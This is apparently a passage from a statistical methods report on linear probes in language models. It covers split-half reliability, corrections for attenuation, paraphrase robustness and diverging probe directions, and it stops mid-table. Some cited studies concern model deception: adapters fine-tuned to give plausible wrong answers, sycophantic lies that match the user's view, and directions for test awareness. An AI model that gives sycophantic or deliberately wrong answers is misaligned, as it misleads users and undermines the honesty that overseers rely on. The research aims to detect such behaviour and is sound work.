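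Split-half estimates for probes can be wrong because some wordings may express the label more clearly than others, and because halves that use the same facts share the quirks of those facts. A weak probe with few test texts will also sometimes give a negative correlation between halves, which makes the result of the Spearman–Brown formula meaningless. For example, r = −0.5 gives a reliability of −2. *Measuring Psychological States Through Semantic Projection* (2026), which scored people's written answers along directions in a text-embedding space, applied the correction only to positive correlations and otherwise left the reliability undefined.

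"Full size" also has a less clear meaning for a probe. The formula describes the average of two half-results. It suits a mean-difference direction from all six wordings, which is exactly the average of the directions from two equal halves before any rescaling to length 1. For probe weights the corrected value is only an approximation, because a logistic regression on all the texts is not the average of two separate regressions.

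A paper that reports the corrected correlation should also report the raw one. If probes trained on different wordings correlate at 0.60, we should expect the same agreement between probes trained on two new sets of that size. The corrected value of 0.75 is an estimate for probes trained on sets twice as large, which nobody has trained yet.

### Separating wording dependence from noise

If probe directions from different wordings have a cosine of 0.35, the probes might depend heavily on wording, or the training sets might be too small to give a stable direction. Comparing this cosine with the cosine between directions from probes trained on the same wordings but different facts can separate these explanations.

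Write the direction from one half as a sum of three parts:

d = c + w + e

The part c is common to all wordings and all samples of facts, w is specific to the wordings in that half, and e is noise, including effects of the particular facts sampled. Assume that c, w and e are mutually orthogonal and that each has the same length in both halves. Assume also that different wordings have orthogonal w parts and different facts have orthogonal e parts.

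If two halves have the same wordings and different facts, they share c and w, so the product of their directions is |c|² + |w|². If the wordings differ as well, they share only c, and the product is |c|². Each direction has squared length |c|² + |w|² + |e|², so the expected cosines are approximately

same wordings, different facts: (|c|² + |w|²) / (|c|² + |w|² + |e|²)

different wordings, different facts: |c|² / (|c|² + |w|² + |e|²)

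Dividing the cosine for different wordings by the cosine for the same wordings cancels the noise:

share common to the wordings = |c|² / (|c|² + |w|²)

With a cosine of 0.35 between different wordings and 0.70 within the same wording, the share is 0.5, so half of the reproducible signal is common to the wordings and the rest is specific to each. Noise accounts for 30% of each direction's squared length. If the same-wording cosine were only 0.37, the share would be 0.95, and the cosine between different wordings would be low mainly because there was too little data.

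This derivation is original to this report rather than an established method, but it describes a real case well. Noël found a cosine of 0.9995 between two test-awareness directions built from the same pair of framings and separate halves of the test items. With different pairs of framings, the cosine was 0.3749. The share is therefore about 0.375 and the noise is negligible, so adding more items wouldn't make the directions from different framings agree. Using the last token instead of the average over all tokens gave cosines of 0.9835 and 0.3520, and a share of 0.36.

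The noise was so small partly because Noël used the same task text in both of the conditions that each direction contrasts. With this design, the direction from a single item had a cosine of 0.9925 with the direction from all the items. On a published set whose items varied in surface form, the cosine was 0.138. A study with few, varied items therefore can't assume that disagreement between its halves comes from wording.

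The derivation breaks down when supposedly different wordings overlap. Noël crossed six ways of announcing a test with six ways of suggesting ordinary use, so two different pairs can have one framing in common. Of the 35 other pairs, five share a given pair's test framing and five share its ordinary-use framing. By Noël's estimate, 27.3% of the directions' variance is common to all the pairs, 39.9% is specific to the test framing and 31.5% to the ordinary-use framing. Averaging over all the different pairs would give

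0.273 + (5/35) × (0.399 + 0.315) = 0.375

which matches the observed cosine. Two pairs with no framing in common would have an expected cosine of only 0.273. The overlap makes the share look larger than it is.

Shared facts cause a similar error, because they give the e parts something in common. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* compared directions from Hausa and Yoruba texts with directions from the same texts after translation into English and back. It used the agreement within each set of texts to calculate the cosine expected if the two directions differed only by independent noise. The observed cosine was higher than expected in all fifteen comparisons. For Hausa in Gemma 4 E2B at the final token, it was 0.889 against an expected 0.814. Dividing the first by the second gives a common share of 1.09, but a share can't exceed 1. The two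 sets of texts came from the same original sentences, so their noise was probably far from independent.

If one group of wordings gives a noisier direction than the other, a single same-wording cosine is not enough. The researcher should measure it for each group and divide by the geometric mean:

share = cos(A, B) / √(cos(A, A′) · cos(B, B′))

A and A′ use the same wordings with different facts, as do B and B′. The model is also less suitable for logistic regression weights than for mean differences, because fitted weights aren't simply the sum of their parts. c includes any cue common to all the wordings, such as length, so a high share doesn't show that the direction represents truth.

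### Why dividing by a reliability is dangerous

Dividing by the geometric mean has the same form as Spearman's 1904 correction for attenuation, which is the tendency of noise to pull a correlation towards zero. The correction estimates the correlation that two measurements would have without noise:

r_corrected = r_observed / √(ρ_X ρ_Y)

where ρ_X and ρ_Y are the reliabilities of the two measurements. The idea explains some results that look contradictory. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), two random halves of a group of human respondents had a rank correlation of 0.35 on a measure of ideological differences across questions. One language model's predictions correlated with a half at 0.47, better than the other half did. The predictions had no sampling noise of their own, so only one side of the comparison was noisy. By Spearman's formula, a perfect prediction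 could have reached about √0.35 = 0.59, though the formula is only approximate for rank correlations.

The correction can give impossible correlations when the reliabilities are themselves estimates and one of them is close to zero. Li and Ni used two scores for how hard an image is to learn: the size of the model's prediction error early in training, and how much its probability for the right class fluctuates during training. They averaged each score over two training seeds, then correlated the two scores across about 500 images in each of the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, a standard image dataset. After correction, the correlation was above 1 in magnitude in 70 of the 100 classes, and the largest was about 24,000.

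Li and Ni used the same two seeds for the correlations and the reliabilities, so the errors in the two could be related. But they also prove that even with separate seeds, and counting only cases where both reliability estimates are positive, the corrected correlation has an infinite mean squared error under fairly weak conditions. The squared correction contains a factor of 1/ρ̂, where ρ̂ is an estimated reliability. If the probability that ρ̂ falls in a small interval just above zero is at least proportional to the interval's width, the average of 1/ρ̂ is infinite, because the integral of 1/t diverges at t = 0. This matters in practice mainly when reliability is low and there are few units (the things measured, here images), because near-zero estimates become extremely rare as the number of units grows.

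The proposed remedy is to correct the correlation only if both reliabilities are distinguishable from zero. If either fails this test, the researcher reports the uncorrected correlation and states that the correction was declined. If both pass, the researcher divides by upper confidence limits for the reliabilities rather than the estimates, which errs towards too small a correction, and then clips the result to between −1 and 1. In the CIFAR-100 demonstration, which used a lenient test, every class had a value within this range, and three classes were left uncorrected.

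Li and Ni tested the remedy in simulations where the true correlation was known. In the settings below, both measurements averaged three replicates and had a reliability of 0.2.

| Units | True correlation | Correction declined | Squared error, uncorrected | Squared error, remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.4 | 87% | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 0.8 | 86% | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| 500 | 0.4 | 12% | 0.105 | 0.048 |

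With 50 units, the remedy mostly just avoids increasing the error. The ordinary correction, cut off at −1 and 1, had an error of 0.52 in the first setting, more than four times the uncorrected error. With 500 units, the remedy more than halves the error. In the second setting, however, a method that sets a minimum reliability by simulation did better, with an error of 0.29. The remedy's confidence limits assume normally distributed noise, and the remedy produces a single value without an interval.

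A probe study will often resemble the settings with 50 units. The invented dataset, for example, has 600 test texts but only 50 test facts, and the twelve texts about one fact are not independent. The test for reliability also needs a score for each unit, so it applies to correlations between scores but not to a single cosine between two directions. For a cosine, the researcher can check the interval around the same-wording value before dividing by it. On Yoruba sentiment in Gemma 4 E2B, the cosine between halves was 0.101, with a 95% interval from −0.100 to 0.302. If a different-wording cosine were 0.05, dividing it by 0.302 would give 0.17 and dividing it by 0.101 would give 0.50, while values near zero would give arbitrarily large positive or negative shares. In that case it's better to report the two cosines and leave out the share.

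When the estimated ceiling on a score is known to be too low, another option is to report a range from the uncorrected score to the corrected one, with the upper end limited to 1, as Maier and colleagues do. This shows the correction without presenting it as a precise estimate.

### What disagreement can show about a probe's errors

Agreement between halves can also help explain why a probe gets something wrong. The model may hold false information that the probe reads correctly, or it may hold no readable information, so the probe is guessing. Both cases can produce the same accuracy, but probes trained on separate data should tend to agree more if they are reading the same false information than if they are guessing.

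An experiment on Qwen2.5-1.5B applied this idea to about 4,000 artificial login sessions. In each session, three failed attempts lock the account and logging out resets the count. The transcript never names the session's current state, which is one of six. A linear probe at layer 18 identified the state correctly 88.6% of the time, compared with 76.9% for a classifier that saw only the transcript. The probe was worst at telling "two failures" from "locked". When the answer depended on the order of events, it chose correctly between those two states 50.8% of the time.

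The experimenters then trained two new probes on separate halves of the sessions and compared their answers on the cases that the original probe had got wrong. The new probes agreed in 34% of these cases. The highest agreement for any pair of states that the original probe had confused was 62%. The experimenters concluded that the model had not kept count and that the original probe had been guessing, although it made those errors with 79% to 93% confidence.

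Whether 34% agreement is low depends on how many states the probes were choosing between. Two probes guessing evenly and independently would agree 17% of the time with six states and 50% of the time with two. With two states, 34% would therefore be below chance for even guessing and would suggest that the probes favor different answers. If one answered "locked" in 80% of cases and the other in 20%, independent answers would agree 32% of the time. At those same rates, two probes that ranked every case identically but used different thresholds would still agree on only 40% of cases. The correlation between their scores would show whether they shared a ranking, and the frequency of each probe's answers would allow a correction for chance agreement.

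The new probes may also have disagreed because each was trained on half as many sessions as the original, too few to reliably learn a faint but real signal. Training pairs of probes on increasing amounts of data would test this. If their agreement kept rising, lack of data would be a likely cause. The experimenters also looked only at cases where the original probe had failed, and probes tend to disagree more on hard cases even when the model has encoded the answer. A useful comparison would be to measure agreement on cases the original probe got right, using the same training size.

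The layer results support the conclusion better, since no layer separated "two failures" from "locked" much better than chance. But the errors followed a pattern that guessing would not produce. Immediately after a failed attempt, the probe identified "two failures" correctly 82% of the time. After two to four uneventful turns it was right 34% of the time, and after five to eight only 10%, mostly because it labelled the sessions "locked". Its accuracy on sessions that really were locked rose from 59% to as much as 96% as uneventful turns accumulated. The probe seems to have responded to how long ago the last failure was, or to something associated with it.

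Two probes that had learned that cue should agree on many of the resulting errors, so breaking down the 34% by the number of uneventful turns would make it easier to interpret. The low agreement is a reason not to treat the errors as a false count that the model holds. It is weaker evidence that the model holds no count at all, because a linear probe can miss information encoded nonlinearly. The experimenters planned to test whether the model would act as though the account were locked, but did not do so.

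## What paraphrase tests have shown about probes

Researchers testing probes on reworded text have reported results ranging from almost no loss to near-chance performance. None of the main studies ran a true paraphrase split-half. Most trained a probe on one wording and tested it on others, without training a second probe on the new wording for comparison. Noël came closest in work on test-awareness, building a separate direction from each pair of framings.

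In an early large comparison, *Factual Confidence of LLMs* (Mahaut, Aina and colleagues, 2024) tested five ways of estimating whether a model knows a fact, using eight models with 7 to 47 billion parameters. The probes were small neural networks rather than linear classifiers, trained on about 54,000 statements such as "Victor Hugo was born in France", half of them false. To test the effect of wording, the researchers had a language model write ten paraphrases of each input, then removed repeats and paraphrases that changed the meaning, leaving about eight. Probes gave the most reliable estimates of the five methods, but the researchers concluded that models' confidence was often unstable across inputs with the same meaning. That conclusion covers all five methods, so it doesn't show how unstable probes in particular are.

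More recent studies disagree about how well probe results hold up under rewording. Haller and colleagues concluded in October 2025 that a model's ability to separate true from false statements depends heavily on the statements' surface form. In May 2026, Zolfaghari reported that AUROC fell from at least 0.9997 to between 0.52 and 0.59 on reworded questions. *The Confidence Manifold*, from February 2026, reported a much smaller fall, from 0.998 to 0.926. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, found that their probe gave similar results for two ways of phrasing opposed statements. *False Sense of Security* (2025) argued that probes for malicious prompts rely on surface patterns.

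| Study | Models | Change to the text | Training and testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahaut and colleagues | Eight, 7B to 47B | Free paraphrase, translation | Trained on one wording, tested on others |
| Haller and colleagues | Ten, 1B to 70B | Typos, punctuation, word order, negation, translation | A new probe for each altered version |
| *The Confidence Manifold* | Qwen2-7B | Four added prefixes | Trained on one wording, tested on others |
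| Zolfaghari | Five, 1.4B to 9B | Synonyms, changed syntax, back-translation | Trained on one wording, tested on others |
| Sadiekh and colleagues | Sixteen, 110M to 9B | Opposed statements, with and without "not" | Probes trained on each set of statement pairs |

### Two drops without a matched baseline

To measure how much a rewording lowers a probe's score, a researcher should test the probe on the same unseen contents in the old wording and the new one. The 0.998 in *The Confidence Manifold* is the probe's score on its own training data, so it can't serve as the baseline for this comparison. The experiment used 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset built around common misconceptions, with one correct and one incorrect answer to each. The probe was trained on answers in their original form, then tested on other questions whose answers began with a prefix such as "The answer is" or "In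 other words". The fall of 0.072 can't be attributed to wording, because the questions changed too and a probe nearly always does better on its own training data.

Other results in the same paper suggest that the prefixes lower probe scores very little. On unseen questions in the original wording, probes at the same layer of Qwen2-7B scored between 0.91 and 0.94, depending on the method. The score for prefixed answers, 0.926, is within that range. The small effect is unsurprising because the rewording is so mild.

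The researchers also measured how far the prefixes moved the activations, within the few dimensions most closely related to correctness. The variance among versions of the same answer was 242.80, and the variance between answers was 4,223.64. If these are two parts of a total, wording's share is

242.80 / (242.80 + 4,223.64) = 5.4%

The paper gives this percentage too, although the fraction printed beside it, 1/17.40, comes to 5.7%. But the paper calls 17.40 an F-ratio, and F-ratios compare mean squares. With five versions of each answer, the between-answer mean square would be five times the true variance between answers, plus the variance within them. The true variance between answers would then be (4,223.64 − 242.80) / 5 = 796.17, and wording's share would be

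242.80 / (242.80 + 796.17) = 23%

The right figure depends on how the researchers computed the two variances. Either way, answers to different questions differ in subject as well as correctness. A high ratio therefore shows that the prefixes moved the activations little compared with all the other differences between answers, including correctness.

Zolfaghari's larger drop needs a different explanation. Zolfaghari made two versions of each model with LoRA, which trains a small add-on, called an adapter, and leaves the original weights unchanged. One version was trained on correct answers and the other on plausible wrong ones. The probe's labels, "honest" and "dishonest", indicate which version produced an activation, not what the model believes. Zolfaghari does not claim that the dishonest version still represents the right answer internally.

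Probes on the original models, before any fine-tuning, scored an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.84, so the texts in the two classes must also have differed. If the texts had been the same, an unchanged model would have produced identical activations for both classes, and the AUROC would have been 0.5. The label in the main experiment therefore reflects both the adapter and the correctness of the answers.

For the paraphrase test, Zolfaghari reworded 106 held-out questions in three ways and scored them with the direction learned from the original wording. The last column below comes from the main experiment, which trained probes on TruthfulQA and tested them, without retraining, on MMLU, a collection of exam questions.

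| Model | Synonyms | Changed syntax | Back-translation | Different questions (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.587 | 0.593 | 0.579 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.552 | 0.554 | 0.548 | 0.993 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.529 | 0.530 | 0.524 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-2B, seed 42 | 0.550 | 0.550 | 0.551 | 0.995 |
| Gemma-2-2B, seed 123 | 0.559 | 0.568 | 0.556 | 0.994 |
| Gemma-2-2B, seed 456 | 0.570 | 0.566 | 0.571 | 0.999 |
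| Pythia-1.4B | 0.553 | 0.562 | 0.544 | 0.913 |

The three Gemma-2-2B rows are separate fine-tuning runs, so they show how the result varies when the researcher remakes the honest and dishonest versions, rather than when the researcher retrains a probe on fixed activations. Probes on the original Gemma-2-2B, before any fine-tuning, also varied, scoring 0.746, 0.720 and 0.724 in the three runs. Fine-tuning can't explain that variation, so the seed must have controlled something else as well, perhaps the choice of questions or their division into folds.

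Zolfaghari concludes that the direction is largely tied to the phrasing of the training questions. The MMLU scores make this hard to believe. The direction worked almost perfectly on MMLU for every model except Pythia, even though an exam question about chemistry differs from a TruthfulQA question in both subject and wording. Replacing some words with synonyms should lower scores less than replacing the whole question. The amount of rewording also made almost no difference, with the three scores in each row within 0.02 of one another.

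A more likely explanation is that the adapters changed. Zolfaghari acknowledges that the paraphrase test may have used a different LoRA configuration from the main experiment, because the original computing environment was lost. A direction that separates one pair of adapters may not separate another. In a control experiment, Zolfaghari trained two adapters on data unrelated to honesty, and a probe distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. The direction separating them had an average absolute cosine similarity below 0.05 with the honesty direction.

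Running the 106 questions in their original wording through the adapters from the paraphrase test would show whether the rewording caused the drop. If the AUROC were still about 0.55, the rewording would not be the cause. The sample is also small, with 106 activations from each version. AUROC therefore has a standard error of about 0.04 at chance, and only the Llama scores are about two standard errors above 0.5.

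The 0.926 and 0.55 results differ mostly because the experiments differ. *The Confidence Manifold* tested a probe for correct answers on very mild rewordings. Zolfaghari reworded whole questions, but the probe was for a property of the fine-tuned models, and the adapters may not have matched. Neither result is a good estimate of how much an ordinary paraphrase reduces a truth probe's performance.

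### Probes retrained on altered text

Haller and colleagues trained a new probe on each altered version of a dataset and tested it on held-out statements altered in the same way. Because each probe was trained on the altered text, it can't do badly because it learned the original wording. The experiment tests how well a probe can decode truth from each version of the text, but not whether one probe works across versions.

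The researchers trained more than 2,000 probes on four datasets. Alterations to the statements included one to five typos, stray punctuation every 5 to 25 characters, and the inverted word order of Yoda in *Star Wars*. They fitted a line to AUROC against average perplexity, so a more negative slope means AUROC falls faster as the text becomes more unusual. On simple true–false statements, every method started at an AUROC of 0.96 or above with Llama 3.1 8B. The slope was −0.43 for a linear probe and −0.46 for a small neural network.

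The decline varied greatly between models. With the neural-network probe on the same dataset, the slope was −1.53 for Llama 3.1 70B but only −0.07 for Gemma-3 4B, with an uncertainty of 0.07. On MMLU the slopes were −5.30 and +0.29, so the Gemma model showed no clear decline. A flat slope can indicate robustness, but it can also occur because the probe started near chance and had little room to fall. For this reason, Haller and colleagues left the 1B Llama model, whose probe started at 0.59, out of a comparison of model sizes.

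The slopes are useful for ranking models, but their scale is hard to interpret. They are described as standardised, but with one predictor, the slope between two fully standardised variables is their correlation, which can't be below −1. A slope of −5.30 must be on some other scale, so it can't be read as a correlation or directly as a loss of AUROC.

The effect also depended on the kind of alteration and the topic. Translation reduced AUROC considerably even though it didn't measurably raise perplexity. Negation had no effect on the retrained probes. Earlier researchers had found that probes trained on ordinary statements failed on negated ones, and Haller and colleagues attribute that failure to the trained probes rather than the model's representations. Among MMLU topics, probe performance declined little for sociology and marketing, but for world history it started high and fell sharply.

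Two features of the design may exaggerate the decline. The researchers chose the best layer for each dataset using the original text and used it for every altered version, so a probe at another layer might have recovered more. Some alterations can also remove information. For example, "The capital of Peru is Lima" has only 27 characters, so five typos could leave the country or the city unrecognisable. Haller and colleagues did not test free paraphrases, so their results are better evidence about damaged, oddly ordered or translated text than about fluent English paraphrases.

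### Pairs of statements with opposite meanings

Sadiekh and colleagues tested whether a probe gives opposite scores to opposed statements. They used Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which trains a linear probe without labels. The researcher adds "Yes" and "No" to each statement and adjusts the probe so that its scores for the two versions add up to about 1, with one close to 0.

Each pair in their data has a safe statement, such as "Feminists advocate equality", and a harmful one on the same subject. They measured conflict between the probe's scores with a contradiction index:

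CI = p(safe, Yes) · p(harmful, Yes) + p(safe, No) · p(harmful, No)

In one example of a good probe, the safe statement scores 0.92 with "Yes" and 0.08 with "No", while the harmful one scores 0.11 and 0.89, so the index is 0.92 × 0.11 + 0.08 × 0.89 = 0.17. A probe that gives every input 0.5 has an index of 0.5.

One dataset had 625 pairs of statements that differ by the word "not". The other had 622 pairs, a mix of such negations and opposed statements written independently. In models with at least two billion parameters, the index differed by an average of 0.073 between the datasets, which Sadiekh and colleagues interpret as robustness to rephrasing. But they compared averages over two sets of opposed statements, and a paraphrase test requires the same statement in two wordings. The difference is also not obviously small, because among layers that separated safe from harmful statements with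 at least 75% accuracy, the median index was 0.410, only 0.09 below the value for a probe that always outputs 0.5.

A more informative control experiment by Sadiekh and colleagues replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt", which removes the contradiction between the statements while keeping the other words. The index changed by an average of 0.322. Detecting "not" could not have reliably separated the original pairs, because the word appeared in 52.8% of the harmful statements and 47.5% of the safe ones. Guessing "harmful" whenever it appeared would be right 52.6% of the time. The large change is therefore some evidence that the probes responded to how "not" changed the meaning. A nonsense string might itself disturb the activations, although the researchers tried other strings and found more consistent results in larger models. This control is closer to the complementary test, which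 changes the content and keeps the wording, than to a paraphrase test.

### Three readings of a failure

Suppose a probe is trained on wording 1 of the invented dataset, "The capital of Peru is Lima", and gets 90% of new facts right in that wording but only 60% in wording 6, "Lima is the capital of Peru". The drop has three possible explanations, each with a different remedy.

The probe may have learned a cue specific to the wording. In wording 1 the last word is the city, so a false statement ends with a word to which the model assigned low probability. A probe on the final token could learn to detect that low probability, which would be much less useful when the last word is "Peru". The model might still represent truth along the same direction in both wordings, but the probe could separate the training statements without finding it. In that case, better training data should produce a better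 probe.

The model may instead encode the content differently under each wording. Truth might lie along one direction in wording 1 and another in wording 6, or the signal might be weaker in wording 6. The probe would then be valid for wording 1, and the researcher would have to limit the claim to that wording or try a different layer or token position.

It is also possible that the paraphrase changed the meaning, so that some of the labels are wrong. If a rewording reverses the truth of 20% of the statements, a probe that is still 90% accurate about the statements as they now stand will appear to be right on

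0.90 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 74%

of them. A fall all the way to 60% would require the rewording to reverse 37.5% of the labels. Reading 30 of the texts would almost certainly reveal an error rate that high, whereas an error rate of 2% or 3% could easily escape notice and would cost only about two points of accuracy. The remedy is to correct the texts.

### How to tell the readings apart

A researcher can distinguish these explanations by also measuring accuracy in wording 6 for a new probe trained on that wording, a probe trained on wordings 1 to 5, and the model's own answers when asked whether each statement is true.

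| Explanation | New probe trained on wording 6 | Probe trained on wordings 1–5 | Model's own answers in wording 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The probe learned wording 1 | High | High | As good as in wording 1 |
| Truth has a different direction in wording 6 | High | Low | As good as in wording 1 |
| Truth is less clearly encoded in wording 6 | Low | Low | Often worse |
| The rewording changed the meaning | Usually low | Low | Often disagree with the labels on the changed texts |

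The new probe shows whether the information is still readable in wording 6, but not whether the first probe learned something specific to wording 1 or the model uses separate directions for different wordings. Training a probe on five wordings helps distinguish these cases. A cue that works only in wording 1 is of little use on the other four, so training favors what the five have in common. If all six wordings share a direction for truth, the probe should also do well on the sixth. If each has its own direction, the probe can do well on the first five and still fail on the sixth.

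The training sets should be the same size in every comparison. The 50 training facts in wording 1 give 100 texts, a true and a false version of each fact. For the mixed training set, the researcher can randomly assign each fact one of wordings 1 to 5 and use it for both versions, which also gives 100 texts. The researcher should also hold out each of the six wordings in turn, because a single held-out wording may happen to be unusually similar to the others.

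An experiment in *The Confidence Manifold* illustrates these patterns, although it changed the dataset and not just the wording. Probes trained on TruthfulQA alone averaged 0.660 AUROC on three other question sets for Qwen2-7B, even though prefixes had made little difference to the same model. Training jointly on several datasets, with the test dataset left out, raised the average to 0.905. For Mistral-7B, it rose from 0.394 to 0.806. In both models, the datasets appear to share a usable direction that training on TruthfulQA alone missed.

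For GPT-2, by contrast, joint training raised the average only from 0.500 to 0.503, although probes trained separately on each of those datasets scored at least 0.61 for all eight models in the comparison. Separate directions would produce this result, but so could a weak signal. A low held-out score can also mean that the training set had too few wordings, or that the shared information is not linear. Failure on a held-out wording is therefore weaker evidence for separate encodings than success is for a shared one.

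Probes trained on TruthfulQA scored below chance, between 0.18 and 0.47, on another question set, HaluEval. A probe trained on HaluEval itself scored 0.99, and the cosine between the two directions had an absolute value of 0.08. Information about correctness on HaluEval was therefore easy to read from the model, but along a different direction. Without the second probe, a researcher might have concluded that the model had no such information.

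The model's own answers help show where a failure arose. If they stay accurate in wording 6, the model has understood the statements, and the fault is more likely to lie in the probe or in where it reads the activations. If they get worse, people should read the statements whose answers changed and check whether the rewording altered their meaning. If it did, the label is wrong; otherwise, the model is handling the two wordings differently.

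Haller and colleagues ran two versions of this check. One used only the MMLU questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form. The probe's AUROC was higher on that subset, but it declined at a similar rate as the text became more unusual, with a slope of −0.67 compared with −0.53 for the full set. The probe therefore degraded even on questions the model had originally answered correctly, though this result does not establish whether the model could still answer the altered versions.

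They also asked the model directly whether each altered statement was correct and used the probabilities of its two possible answers as a score. On the true–false statements with Llama 3.1 8B, this score had a slope of −0.64, steeper than either probe's. The model's judgements got worse along with the probes, so the probes alone are unlikely to explain the decline. The model may have had difficulty with unusual text, or the typos may have removed part of the meaning.

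When the statements contained a negation, the model's answers became less accurate but the retrained probes did not. A model can therefore answer badly while the relevant information remains readable in its activations. Less accurate answers are a reason to examine the texts more closely, but they don't prove that the information is gone.

### What a pass leaves open

Paraphrase tests can't detect whether a probe relies on cues that survive rewording, such as names. Mahaut and colleagues created false statements by replacing one name with another of the same type, as in "Victor Hugo was born in China". "Victor Hugo" probably occurs with "France" far more often than with "China" in ordinary text, and a good paraphrase keeps the names. A probe that tracked how strongly a model associates two names could then do well in every wording without tracking truth.

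To expose this probe, the researcher needs questions whose familiar answer is false, rather than more paraphrases. TruthfulQA contains many such questions. In *The Confidence Manifold*, asking Qwen2-7B directly whether an answer was true gave an AUROC of 0.48 on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.93 to 0.95 on three other datasets. A classifier that compared each activation with the average activations for correct and incorrect answers still reached 0.93 on TruthfulQA. If it had only tracked an answer's plausibility under the model, it should have done about as badly as the model's own answers.

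TruthfulQA could still have other regularities. For example, if correct answers tend to be more cautious than incorrect ones, a probe might learn to detect caution. Neither adding "To be precise" to both kinds of answer nor paraphrasing them faithfully would remove that difference, because caution depends partly on what an answer claims. To remove it, the researcher would have to write confident correct answers and cautious incorrect ones.

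Paraphrase tests can miss confounds that are not in the text. Zolfaghari's control probe could identify which of two adapters a model was using even though neither had learned anything about honesty. Rewording a question doesn't change the adapter, so a probe that detects the adapter could pass a paraphrase test perfectly. To check for this, researchers who compare fine-tuned models can train more pairs of adapters on unrelated data, as Zolfaghari did, and measure how much of the probe's signal comes from fine-tuning itself.

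## Why probes with high accuracy can disagree in direction

Retraining a probe on different facts with the same wording can produce almost the same accuracy but a very different direction. Some of this disagreement comes from small training sets and shrinks as they grow. The rest arises because the direction that best separates two classes usually differs from the direction between their averages, and more data doesn't remove that difference.

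### More dimensions than examples

Suppose a probe is trained on two texts, a true one with activation (1, 1) and a false one with activation (−1, −1). The weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) all separate them perfectly, as does any other pair of weights with a positive sum, but they can classify new texts differently. An activation of (1, −0.5) scores 1 with the weights (1, 0), −0.5 with (0, 1) and 0.5 with (1, 1).

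A probe trained on a single wording in the invented dataset has 4,096 weights but only 100 training texts. At least 3,996 independent directions are at right angles to every training activation, so changing the weights along any of them leaves all 100 training scores unchanged. If no training activation is a linear combination of the others, the probe can fit any labels, including random ones, so perfect training accuracy is no evidence that the model encodes truth.

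Researchers usually settle the choice by regularisation, which penalises large weights:

loss = average log loss + (α/2)|w|²

Log loss measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the labels. A component of w at right angles to every training activation would raise the penalty without lowering the log loss, so the fitted w has no such component. The fitted w is therefore a weighted sum of the training activations, and training on different facts gives a different sum.

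The probe's direction, w, also depends on the penalty strength, α. With classes of equal size and a very large α, w points along the difference between the class means, measured in the probe's coordinates. As α shrinks, w turns towards the direction that leaves the widest gap between the classes, and that direction can depend on a few texts near the boundary.

This choice can determine whether a finding appears. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect several kinds of falsehood, including sycophantic lies, in which a model changes its answer to match the user's. In three Llama models, the direction for sycophantic lies was closer to the other truth directions before chat training than after it. In two Qwen models, the same difference appeared with α = 1 but not with α = 10⁻⁴.

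Even with plenty of data, a model may have several directions that a probe could use to classify statements accurately. Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all their datasets together, removed its direction from the activations, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated this. The first five directions were at right angles to one another, yet each classified statements well across all the datasets. The first direction had accuracies between 85% and 100%.

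A direction with good accuracy also didn't necessarily improve the model's answers. In a steering test on Llama-8B, most directions specific to one kind of truth slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers, but a direction that worked across all kinds slightly reduced it.

### When the best classifier points away from the mean difference

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, gave a two-dimensional example for researchers who decode brain recordings. The label Z is +1 or −1, and an activation has two coordinates:

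x₁ = Z + η₁

x₂ = η₂

The noise terms η₁ and η₂ are normally distributed, with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. In a language model, x₁ might encode both whether a statement is true and how familiar the names in it are, while x₂ encodes only familiarity.

The class averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the mean difference lies along x₁. The best linear classifier multiplies that difference by the inverse of the noise covariance Σ:

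w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋) ∝ (1, −c·s₁/s₂)

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) gives the derivation. With s₁ = s₂ = 1 and c = 0.8, the weights are proportional to (1, −0.8). Scoring texts by x₁ alone gives 84% accuracy. Subtracting 0.8x₂ lowers the noise variance from 1 to 0.36, which raises accuracy to 95%. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor because it helps only by removing noise from another variable.

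The angle is much wider if s₂ is 0.1 instead of 1. The best weights are then proportional to (1, −8), and their cosine with the mean difference is 0.12, but accuracy stays at 95%. Someone who read the weights as importance would conclude that x₂ matters eight times as much as x₁, although x₂ has no relation to the label. The score isn't correlated with x₂ either, because the subtraction removes the noise that the two coordinates share. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) uses such examples to question what it means for a model to "use" a feature.

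A probe's weights therefore suit detection, while the mean difference suits a description of how the classes' activations differ. The activation pattern of Haufe and colleagues converts weights into such a description:

a = Cov(h)·w

In the example with equal spreads, x₁ has a variance of 2, x₂ has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.8, all including the variation due to the label. The pattern is (2 − 0.8 × 0.8, 0.8 − 0.8) = (1.36, 0), which points along the mean difference.

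*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* compared the directions of probe weights and activation patterns in language models. The experimenters copied each hidden state along a model's written reasoning into a run in which the model had to answer at once, then labelled the state by whether that answer was correct. Across 150 sets of probes trained on these labels, the median cosine between weights and activation pattern was 0.30 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

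The pattern and the mean difference had a median cosine of 0.99. This is less informative than it looks, because the two are exactly parallel for a linear classifier fitted by least squares without a penalty.

### Sentiment directions in three languages

*Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* measured how well sentiment directions reproduce when the topics change. For each of English, Hausa and Yoruba, the researchers had 25 topics with four pairs of messages per topic. Each pair had one pleased message and one annoyed message. They used ten topics to choose a layer and the other fifteen for the result.

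They split the fifteen topics into groups of seven and eight, computed a mean-difference direction from each group and took the cosine between the two directions. The reported agreement is the average over 100 such splits. They also trained a logistic regression probe on the ten selection topics and tested it on the other fifteen. The table gives agreement at the final token, with the probe's accuracy at the same layer in brackets.

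| Model | English | Hausa | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|
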